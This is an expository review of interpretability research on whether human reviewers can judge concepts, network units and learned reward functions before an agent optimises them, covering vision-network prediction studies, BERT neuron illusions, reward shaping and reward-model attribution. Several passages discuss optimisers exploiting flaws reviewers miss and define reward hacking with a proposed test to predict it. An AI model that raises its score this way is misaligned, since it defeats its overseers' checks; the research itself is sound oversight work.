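This study also gives something close to the two error rates of a gate. In the bird task, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. About a third of participants never changed anything, which lowers all four figures. People also change concepts to see what will happen, which accounted for nearly three quarters of the changes that lay people made to accurate models in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025). These people were checking whether a concept applied to one picture, not whether "striped chest" should influence the answer at all.

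In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), six computer science students reviewed the concepts that bird and pet classifiers had learned and marked the spurious ones for removal. Their instructions warned them about shortcuts, with the wolf and the snow as an example. When a model showed each concept as a set of image patches, pairs of reviewers agreed on 98% of the bird concepts and 82% of the pet concepts. When each concept was a word or phrase, agreement fell to 51% for birds and 45% for pets. A phrase evidently leaves more room for disagreement about whether a concept is relevant, even though it is easier to read than ten image patches.

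Removing a concept did not reliably remove its influence. Enouen and Galhotra measured accuracy on the group of images where each model did worst, because a shortcut does the most harm where it suggests the wrong label. Removal raised this accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4% for bird classifiers built on patches, but lowered it from 25.8% to 13.9% for those built on phrases, apparently because they had few other useful concepts to use instead. Ordinary retraining on the same data restored the shortcut through related concepts. A classifier without "beach", "harbor" and "lake" began to use "water", and "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" for land birds.

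To fix this, the researchers also used the reviewers' judgements to change the training data. They scored every training image for the rejected concepts, gave more weight to images where those concepts did not occur with their usual class, and mixed pictures of the rejected concepts into other images. Accuracy on the worst group then rose to 79.4% for the patch models and 51.9% for the phrase models, although the phrase models' accuracy varied widely between runs.

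## Predicting what a unit in an image network responds to

A concept bottleneck model lists its concepts. Most networks do not, so a reviewer has to work out what each *unit* responds to. In an image network, a unit is usually one channel, a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, and its *activation* is the filter's average output. The reviewer looks at images that activate the unit strongly and tries to see what they have in common. Someone who understands the unit should be able to predict how it will respond to new images, and several experiments since 2020 have tested whether people can. People predicted well when the new images were extreme cases and much less well otherwise.

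### Finding or making the images

The simplest source of images is a dataset. Researchers run every image in it through the network, rank the images by how strongly they activate the unit, and show the reviewer the first few, which are called the unit's *top-activating examples*.

The alternative is *feature visualization*, which creates an image from scratch. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, describes the method. It starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation:

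x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image, a is the unit's activation and η is a small step size. Gradient saliency maps use the same kind of derivative.

An image optimised only for a unit's activation is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in particular. Researchers therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each optimisation step so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain. They can also make the image conform to a learned model of natural photographs, which gives the most realistic pictures but makes it unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the model. If a unit's activation became part of an agent's objective, and the agent had close control over the input, the agent might produce the noise that these constraints had kept out of the reviewer's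 picture.

A single optimised image can also mislead by showing only part of what a unit responds to. One image in *Feature Visualization* contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimised several images together, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which no single label describes.

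Olah and his co-authors thought the main advantage of optimised synthetic images was that they should contain only what causes a unit's activation, whereas photographs also contain things that merely occur alongside the cause. If so, people should predict a unit's behaviour better from synthetic images than from photographs.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict what units in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, respond to. For each unit, a participant saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

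In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images, 92% with natural ones, and close to chance with none. The researchers had included the natural images only as a baseline. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster, and more confidently, with natural images than with synthetic ones. Natural images again gave better results in a second experiment with 23 people. There was no significant difference between lay people and participants who knew this kind of network, and units that looked especially interpretable were not significantly easier than units the researchers picked at random.

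Borowski and colleagues add that they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and could not explain how participants had done it. Participants may have matched the pictures by general resemblance without being able to put the concept into words. Such matching is enough to pass this test, but a reviewer deciding whether a concept belongs in an objective needs to know what the concept is.

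### Covering part of a photograph

People who know what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict the effect of removing that cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a plain square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers, and two of the authors also took the test.

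People were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% or 67% with natural photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The two authors, who had designed the task, did only one to six percentage points better than the crowd workers. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, which requires no information about the unit, was right 63% of the time. The synthetic images helped a little, but they did not reveal what caused the unit to respond any better than photographs did.

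### Newer networks and less extreme images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to interpret, since they have more units and each could have a narrower role. They repeated the choice between two photographs with 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

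With natural examples, people scored about 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old by then, and people scored slightly lower on the most recent designs.

The researchers then used less extreme test photographs, a change that matters more for a gate. In the original version, they ranked the photographs in ImageNet, a standard training set of about 1.28 million images, by how strongly they activated each unit. They took the strongly activating reference images from the top 180 and the strongly activating test photographs from the next 20, so both came from the top 200, or about one photograph in 6,400. For two of the networks, they repeated the test with the same reference images but took test photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation.

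Accuracy dropped steeply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others, but about 12,800 photographs activate it even more strongly. The reference images come from a tiny part of the unit's activation range and give little information about the rest.

Part of the drop is unavoidable, because less extreme photographs differ less in activation and are harder to tell apart. The researchers considered whether moderate activations might have a different cause from extreme ones, which would make the harder test unfair. In a sample of units, they found that activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which they took as evidence against a separate cause. But several causes can together produce such a curve. And if moderate activations did have another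 cause, a reviewer who had seen only the top examples would have misunderstood the unit, and the test should detect that misunderstanding.

The units that people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder versions, so reviewers can't use their success on extreme examples to decide which units they understand. Confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for most networks when people had natural examples, but for at most two networks when they had synthetic ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) concluded more generally in *Don't trust your eyes* that people cannot rely on feature visualizations to explain how a network processes natural images unless they already know a lot about the network.

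### One neuron with several meanings

The examples that activate a unit most depend on the dataset as well as on the unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences that activated it most.

Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A reviewer would probably have labelled the neuron "song titles". Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those about historical events that began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, it responded to descriptions of people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set looked consistent, so a reviewer who saw only one would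 have had no reason to doubt a label based on it.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, and in 82% of the 33 sets for *random directions*, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers. They did so in only 14% of the 29 sets of sentences drawn at random. The comparison therefore gave no sign that neurons were more meaningful than random directions. Across four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

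This happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so we can picture sentences as points in a space where those on the same topic lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close together, so they often share a topic. Different datasets occupy different parts of the space, so the topic changes with the dataset. The annotators also contributed. One found patterns in just over half of the sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

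If inspectors approved a direction whenever its top examples shared a theme, they would approve random directions about as often as real neurons. Researchers now usually look for directions with sparse autoencoders instead of interpreting single neurons, but people often label the resulting features from top examples too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues leave open the possibility that BERT has meaningful directions. They divided each neuron's full range of activations into five bands and counted how often common words appeared in each. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent across the bands in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing interpretations on more than one dataset.

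### When a label fits only the top examples

Even with a suitable dataset, a label can fit every top example and still be wrong. In the usual test, people look at a unit's top-activating images and judge whether the label describes them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that this test measures only the share of highly activating images that contain the labelled concept. It does not measure how many images contain the concept but fail to activate the unit.

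Suppose a unit responds only to Dalmatians, and 10,000 test images include 1,000 dogs, 100 of them Dalmatians. The label "dog" would get a perfect score because all of the top images show dogs, but it would wrongly predict that the unit responds to the other 900 dogs.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead measure the correlation between label and activation over all the images:

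ρ = average of (a − μₐ)(c − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

Here a is the unit's activation on an image, and c is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if not. μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of a and c. If the unit in the example is either on or off, its activation has a correlation of 0.30 with "dog" and 1 with "Dalmatian".

Having people check every image for the concept is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that it would cost about $600 to test one label on one unit. They reduced this about thirtyfold by showing people mainly the images that mattered most to the correlation, then correcting for the uneven selection. They used a cheap image model to estimate which images mattered most.

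The other problem was human error, since crowd workers were wrong 13% of the time in a trial with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard". If 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept, a person with that error rate will correctly mark 87 of them but also mark 1,287 images that do not contain it. To deal with this, Oikarinen and colleagues combined several people's answers using Bayes' rule. When a concept occurs in 1% of images, one "yes" means there is a 6% chance that it is present. Three "yes" answers out of three raise the chance to 75%, if people make their mistakes independently.

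### Better than chance

Defenders of these methods can reply that people did better than chance in all the main experiments, sometimes by a wide margin. People who picked the right photograph 92% of the time must have learned something about the unit.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy on new cases with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. When people choose between two photographs, their accuracy without the explanation is higher than the 50% expected from guessing. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated this task but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People were still right 60% of the time for one network, ResNet-50,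 and 53.6% for another. They could compare the new photographs with the weakly activating images and rule one out.

| Task and reference images | Accuracy with explanation | Accuracy without | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, natural (GoogLeNet) | 92% | about 50% | about 84% |
| Two photographs, synthetic (GoogLeNet) | 82% | about 50% | about 64% |
| Two photographs, natural (ResNet-50) | 83% | 60% | about 58% |
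| Covered patch, synthetic (GoogLeNet) | 67% | 60% | about 18% |

For the "without" figures, people tested on GoogLeNet saw no reference images, while people tested on ResNet-50 still saw the weakly activating ones. Part of the gap between the first row and the third may therefore come from knowing what the unit does not respond to. A reviewer could not tell from that knowledge alone what an agent would pursue if the unit became part of its objective.

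So the reply is correct about extreme photographs, but it is much weaker for moderate activations and for the covered patches, where the explanations prevented fewer than one in five errors.

### Testing the reviewer at a gate

A gate could require the same kind of test before a reviewer can approve a concept. The reviewer would study the examples and then predict the unit's response to inputs they have not seen. These inputs should include some that activate the unit moderately and some near misses, such as other spotted dogs for the supposed Dalmatian unit, and should come from more than one dataset. Mixing in a few random directions without telling the reviewer would show whether they find meaning in any direction they are shown.

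Such a test can be short. Suppose that someone who has not understood a unit guesses correctly 60% of the time, and someone who has understood it is right 90% of the time. With 20 test cases and a pass mark of 16, about 5% of the first group and 96% of the second would pass. The answers are easy to check, because anyone with access to the network can run an input through it and read off the activation. By contrast, a person judging whether the diamond is still in the SmartVault may have no way to find out.

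A pass still covers only inputs like those in the test, and an optimiser may look elsewhere.

### Prediction tests from 2025 and 2026

Colin and colleagues used a task that participants could not solve by elimination. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, a newer type of image network. For each feature, participants saw an image optimised to activate it, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph. Participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses, including responses from a second task in which people described the feature in words.

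A click's score depends on how active the feature is at that spot compared with the rest of the photograph. A spot of average activity scores 50, and the most active spot scores 100. A network trained on labelled images had a median score of 86. Four general-purpose networks of about the same size, trained without such labels, scored between 71 and 80, so people could locate many of their features reasonably well. But the test used only photographs in which the feature had mattered to the network's output, so participants saw no near misses and never had to recognise that a feature was absent.

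People did better with networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions. The comparison covered only six networks, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the shortcut study, in which tags were easier to detect than a blurred background. A network's performance on its own tasks did not predict how well people understood its features.

People's confidence did not indicate how well they understood the features either. When describing features in words, they were most confident about those of a network called DINOv2, even though it had the lowest score for clicks and different people's descriptions of its features agreed least. This is a clear case of illusory understanding, which clarity ratings cannot detect. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for instance, four people and two AI models described synthetic images of 100 features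 and rated their clarity from 1 to 4. All the raters preferred the paper's new method, but the ratings did not measure whether the images helped anyone predict what a feature would do.

Software can also take the test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* describes a common version in which a language model predicts a neuron's activations from its label, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the choice between two photographs and found that the results agreed well with those from people. This let them score more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, according to the project's website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

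Automated scores can be wrong for the same reason as the classifiers with planted shortcuts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines public data for evaluating explanations of language models and finds structural shortcuts that can inflate the scores. As its title suggests, a scorer may do well without using the explanation. The remedy is to repeat the test with an uninformative explanation and see how far the score falls, as Colin and colleagues did with people.

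## Reading a learned reward function before training on it

A learned reward function is the objective itself, so a fault in it becomes part of what the agent pursues. Developers usually test one by training an agent on it and watching the agent's behavior. This can be expensive, and if the agent behaves badly, they can't tell whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined the reward functions directly. They expected a reward to be easier to understand than a *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions. A person can know what an agent is trying to achieve without being able to predict each action it will take.

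Early researchers who inspected learned reward functions found several rules that nobody had intended, but their tools also flagged differences in reward that had little effect on behaviour. Some later researchers tried to remove those differences before people inspect the reward function, while others measured how well people understand a reward function after it has been explained to them. Nobody in this field has yet measured how often people approve a bad reward function.

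### Rules nobody intended

Michaud and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the true reward on examples of expert play. This is easier than most reward learning, which has to infer the reward from noisy human judgements. In their simplest environment, an agent moves around an 11 × 11 grid and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which is placed at random in the top left or bottom right. The learned reward R(s, s′) takes images of the grid before (s) and after (s′) a move.

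The researchers made gradient saliency maps of the reward instead of a class score, using |∂R/∂s| for the picture before the agent's move and |∂R/∂s′| for the picture after it. The true rule depends on the first picture, because the agent covers the goal block when it arrives and the second picture no longer shows where the goal was. But almost all the saliency fell on the second picture. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a different rule, which gives a reward of 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is.

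The researchers confirmed the guess with pictures they made by hand. With no goal in the grid, the network gave a reward of about 1. With two goals, one of which the agent had just reached, it gave about 0. With many goals, the reward was negative. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to form a hypothesis and then altered inputs to test it. They read the maps themselves and recruited no other reviewers.

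Michaud and colleagues trained agents on a learned reward function that gives reward when the goal is missing. In a grid that always had two goals, these agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, though a reviewer would presumably have rejected the function before training. The learned function's outputs in that grid were wrong in absolute terms, about 0 at a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere, but reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else. The function would fail badly in a grid that contained an object for removing goals, because the agent would head for that object.

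The researchers also studied two Atari games by blurring one region of the screen at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the reward network depended mostly on the position of the ball, which makes sense. In Seaquest, it depended on the score display. Seaquest updates the display at the same moment it gives a reward, so the network could predict the reward by detecting a change in the digits. This shortcut doesn't work in Breakout because the display updates one step after the reward.

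They then trained agents with and without the display, and measured the points each agent won:

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | No | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Without the display, the Seaquest network's output became much noisier, as expected from the map. But the agent trained on that output still scored 58% as many points as one trained on the true reward, a higher ratio than either Breakout agent achieved with a network that relied on the right thing. Each condition has only one figure, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, a reviewer who approved the Breakout reward and rejected the Seaquest reward would have gained nothing in these tests.

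### Different numbers, same behaviour

Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat every change in a network's output as equally important, which is wrong for a reward function. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the outputs but not the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change two outputs only slightly and still send the agent to a different state.

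*Potential shaping* is a less obvious way to change a reward without changing what it favours. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state, and adjusts the reward for each move:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. The agent multiplies a reward by γ once for each step it has to wait for it. The state that ends an episode has a potential of 0.

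A grid has four squares, with the start A in one corner, the goal G in the opposite corner, and B and C in the other two. The agent must move at each step, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the episode ends at G. The original reward is 1 for entering G and 0 for everything else. B has a potential of 10, and every other square has a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
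| A to B | 0 | 9 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 |
| A to C | 0 | 0 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 |
| B to G | 1 | −9 |
| C to G | 1 | 1 |

The shaped reward leaves the values of the routes through B and C unchanged, although its individual rewards look alarming. Entering B gives nine times the original reward for reaching the goal, and going from B to the goal gives a penalty. Together, these two steps are worth 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9, the same as under the original reward. Moving back and forth between A and B forever is worth 0, because each gain of 9 is followed by a loss of 10, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

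This works for any potential because the agent gains γΦ on entering a state and loses Φ on leaving it one step later, and the two cancel after discounting. Only the potential of the starting state remains. It lowers the value of every plan by the same amount, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

A much smaller change can keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the original reward also gave 0.3 each time the agent entered B and subtracted nothing when it left. Going through B to the goal would return 1.2, but moving between A and B forever would return about 1.58, so the agent would do that instead. A reviewer comparing these rewards by eye would probably reject the harmless one with the 9s and 10s in it and accept the one with the added 0.3.

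### Simplifying a reward before people look at it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, used this equivalence to make rewards easier to read. They searched for the simplest of the rewards that imply the same behaviour and showed people that one. A small network represented the potential Φ, and they trained it by gradient descent to minimise a measure of the reward's complexity. One measure is the average of |r′| over many moves, which favours a reward that is 0 almost everywhere. Another is the average difference between the rewards of consecutive moves, which favours a reward that changes smoothly. They also tried logarithmic versions of both.

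Minimising the first cost over all six moves in the four-square grid would give potentials of 0.9 for A and 1 for B and C. The reward is then 0 for every move towards the goal and −0.19 for each move back to A. The absolute values add up to 0.38, compared with 29 for the shaped reward and 2 for the original. The new reward is easy to read, but it isn't the one the designer wrote, and entering the goal now gives no reward. A reviewer who didn't know that it was equivalent to the original would reject it.

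Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid, where it came close to recovering the original reward. They started with a reward of 1 on a single goal square and disguised it with three potentials, one of them random. After preprocessing, the goal square stood out again. The method also recovered a reward for following a diagonal path to the goal, which is harder because that reward is not mostly zeros.

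Preprocessing worked less well on rewards learned from data. In the grid, rewards learned from simulated preferences still looked very noisy afterward, and rewards learned from demonstrations did not become readable either. In mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the processed rewards were much simpler than the learned ones, though some noise remained. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably shows real errors in the learned rewards, since the method removed nearly all the shaping that they had added to the true reward themselves. If so, whatever remains after preprocessing deserves a reviewer's attention.

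Jenner and Gleave judged readability by looking at plots of the rewards before and after simplification. They did not test whether other people could use the plots to predict an agent's behaviour or find a fault in the reward. They also point out that equivalent rewards have the same best possible policy, but real training may find that policy with one reward and miss it with another. An agent trained on the original reward therefore might not do what the simplified one suggests.

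### What people understand from an explanation

The human studies mostly come from Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah at MIT, who began with rewards of a simpler form:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Each φ is a named feature, and each w is its weight. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposes comparing several ways to explain a reward function. One gives people all the weights, another gives only a subset of the features, and a third groups related features into an *abstraction*. For example, a robot's separate penalties for approaching vases, mirrors and wine glasses could become one penalty for approaching fragile objects.

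*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that people understood rewards with more features less well and found them more work. Telling people the reward directly was effective regardless of the number of features, but telling them all or nearly all of the reward increased their workload. Abstractions were the second most effective way to help people understand the reward. When the reward was complex, abstractions also reduced the workload, and people rated them more highly.

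In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) generated the abstractions automatically to vary how detailed and accurate they were. In one experiment, every square of a 5 × 5 grid had a reward between −1 and 1. Each abstraction divided the squares into one to eight groups and showed them as a heatmap. Its error, called *distortion*, was the average squared difference between the true rewards and the best guess from the groups. Some abstractions grouped squares with similar rewards. Others grouped squares by row or column, which was about as detailed but less accurate.

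Fifty-one people completed this experiment, and the analysis covered 45 of them. Participants ranked squares by reward and drew the best path across the grid. The path score compares the reward on the person's path, R(H), with the best and worst possible:

score = 1 − (R(best) − R(H)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

When rewards were scattered at random, distortion had a correlation of −0.83 with the ranking score and −0.68 with the path score. When rewards decreased smoothly with distance from one square, the correlations were −0.97 and −0.63. The line Sanneman and colleagues fitted to both grids gives a path score of about 1 with no distortion and 0.58 with a distortion of 0.2. More detailed abstractions also took more work, although the correlation was significant only for the random grid when they analysed the two grids separately.

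A second experiment, with 47 people, attached the rewards to colours. Distortion again correlated with worse rankings (−0.47 and −0.40), but it had no significant effect on the path score. People who understood what an agent values could not always work out what it should do. Some people found the best path by luck, and everyone had to look up the colours in one picture and use them in another.

These results are the best evidence here that people can understand a reward function at all. But the participants were learning a reward that was correct by definition, and nobody asked them whether to accept it. Abstractions also have a weakness when people use them to decide whether to approve a reward. If seven squares are worth 0.1 each and an eighth is worth 0.9, an abstraction that groups all eight shows only their average, 0.2, and hides the one square an optimiser would favour. In *Transparent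 Value Alignment*, a thesis covering the whole series of experiments, Sanneman (2023) found abstractions promising but stressed that they have to suit the task and the user.

More explanation can also make people's predictions worse. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the group that saw neither. But the people who saw both also had a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action less accurately than any other group.

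### Rejecting an explanation and revising the reward

A reviewer who rejects a reward could also help to correct it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) proposed a procedure for doing this in inverse reinforcement learning, called REVEALE. Its example is a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which drivers stop for people walking dogs. The recordings never show a dog alone, so they fit a reward for stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag.

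The car picks the most probable candidate reward function and explains it in a situation from the recordings. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), by the same researchers, gives a sample explanation that assigns 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the two together and 0.1 to other objects. The tester can infer from the low figure for dogs that the car may not stop for a dog by itself, a situation that appears in no recording. The tester rejects the explanation, the car offers another based on a different candidate, and the tester says which is closer to the right reasoning. The car then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and repeats the process until an explanation passes every test.

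In the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum and the explanation is its gradient, each comparison of two random explanations halves the remaining candidate reward functions on average. Removing a fraction x of the candidates takes log₂(1/(1 − x)) comparisons, or seven for 99%. In practice, Mahmud and colleagues used 64 comparisons for weighted-sum rewards and 256 for rewards computed by a neural network.

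They tested the method in five small simulated environments and averaged the results over 60 runs. In the dog environment, the best possible average reward was −2.00. Learning from recordings alone gave −4.19, and adding feedback on gradient explanations gave −2.01. But feedback on saliency maps gave −15.6, far worse than no feedback. The maps showed the absolute value of the gradient, so they indicated that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them.

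The study reports no human participants, and its proofs assume that the tester is always right. In the version for weighted sums, a reward that conflicts with any answer gets a probability of zero, so one mistaken comparison can permanently rule out the correct reward. A tester who gets 1% of comparisons wrong has about a 47% chance of making at least one mistake in 64 comparisons. The neural network version penalises conflicts but doesn't rule them out, so it should tolerate mistakes better.

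*Explaining Learned Reward Functions With Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) also used a model in place of a human reviewer. Each explanation shows two alternative courses of action and the reward each would receive. After learning from these pairs, the model predicted the reward of new courses of action more accurately. People might learn less from the same pairs.

### Reward models for language

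The reward models that developers use to train chatbots are far larger than any of these, but their last step is simple. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of activations h, and the reward is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

r = w · h + b

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that uses this fact. Each layer adds numbers to h, so the library can split the final score exactly into one contribution per component. It can also swap a component's activations between a better and a worse answer and measure how much the score changes. Nadaf released the library in April 2026, with tests on two open reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of answers for each.

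The two measurements disagreed. For one pair of answers, the last block of Skywork-Reward contributed 5.60 to the difference in score, more than any other component, but swapping its activations had almost no effect. Swapping those of the first block changed the score by 30.31. Across all 64 components, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Replacing an early block disturbs everything the network computes afterwards, so a large effect doesn't necessarily mean the preference is located there. Nadaf also tested only one pair of answers for each of three categories in each model. Even so, a large contribution clearly doesn't establish a large causal effect, and a reviewer could easily misread a chart of contributions as showing causes.

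Nadaf also looked for directions in the activations that correspond to named concepts, by contrasting answers with and without each concept. In Skywork-Reward, moving the activations towards any of the six concepts raised the score, even though two of them, "confidence" and "hedging", are nearly opposites. When Nadaf compared whole answers, however, the model gave confident ones lower scores, though that comparison used only two pairs and is weak evidence. The directions may share some general quality that isn't reflected in their labels. A reviewer who relied on the labels would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one of the directions.

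Sparse autoencoders offer a finer breakdown. If an autoencoder rewrites h as features with strengths fᵢ and directions dᵢ, the score is approximately the sum of fᵢ(w · dᵢ) plus a constant, so each unit of a feature's strength changes the score by about a fixed amount, w · dᵢ. Nadaf has included this in the library but not yet run the experiment. Two designs from 2025, SARM and SparseRM, compute the reward directly from such features. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* describes a way to learn a reward as a decision tree from people's preferences. With any of these methods, a reviewer could in principle read a list of what the model rewards and remove an item, though the check would be only as good as the description of each item.

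The library's *distortion index* (unrelated to the distortion of an abstraction) is meant to predict *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The index estimates how well a set of tests covers each quality that people want in an answer, and the agent is expected to sacrifice the qualities the tests cover worst. To check this, Nadaf suggests leaving one quality out of the evaluation on purpose, computing the index, training a language model against the reward, and seeing whether the predicted quality is the one that gets worse. Nobody has reported running the experiment. If the prediction held, reviewers could use the index to identify the qualities at risk before training began, which they have not been able to do reliably with saliency maps or contribution charts.

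## Teaching a robot arm a new feature

Inspecting a reward function shows what is in it, but the user may care about something it leaves out. A robot arm carrying a cup of coffee might have features for its height above the table and the tilt of the cup, but none for its distance from a laptop. It could then carry the coffee over the keyboard. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method, FERL, that lets the user teach the arm the missing feature and then adds it to the reward.

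In a small study, people taught the arm features that came much closer to the intended ones than to random functions. But FERL does not let the user inspect what the arm has learned. The arm starts using a new feature as soon as training ends.

### A push the robot cannot explain

The process begins when the user pushes the arm off its path. The arm has to work out whether the features it already has can account for the push, using a test from Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. It calculates how the push changes its known features along the rest of the path, then finds the weakest push that would have changed them by the same amount. Its confidence that it understands the push is

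β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u\* is the weakest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is a constant for the cost of effort.

Suppose height is the arm's only feature. The user pushes sideways with a strength of 10, which also lowers the hand slightly. The weakest push that would have lowered it as much is a downward push of 1, so the difference in the formula is 10² − 1² = 99. If the user had pushed almost straight down, so that the weakest equivalent was 9.9, the difference would have been about 2 and the confidence about 50 times higher. In FERL, the arm stops and asks to be taught a new feature when the confidence is below 0.1.

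When 12 people made deliberate corrections, the confidence was significantly higher if the arm had the relevant feature. But the test can fail when features are correlated. The researchers asked people to demonstrate carrying a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, and the arm had no feature for distance from the body. Some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop, which the arm did have a feature for, and the test gave high confidence that people cared about the laptop. An arm that makes this mistake never requests a new feature, so there is no new concept for anyone to inspect.

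### Feature traces and the loss

To teach "near the laptop", the user places the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The recorded sequence of states is called a *feature trace*. The user gives several traces, in different directions and from different heights. People are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences, but a trace only requires them to order the states from strongest to weakest.

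A small neural network φ learns to give each state s a value. The probability that s outranks another state s′ is

P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

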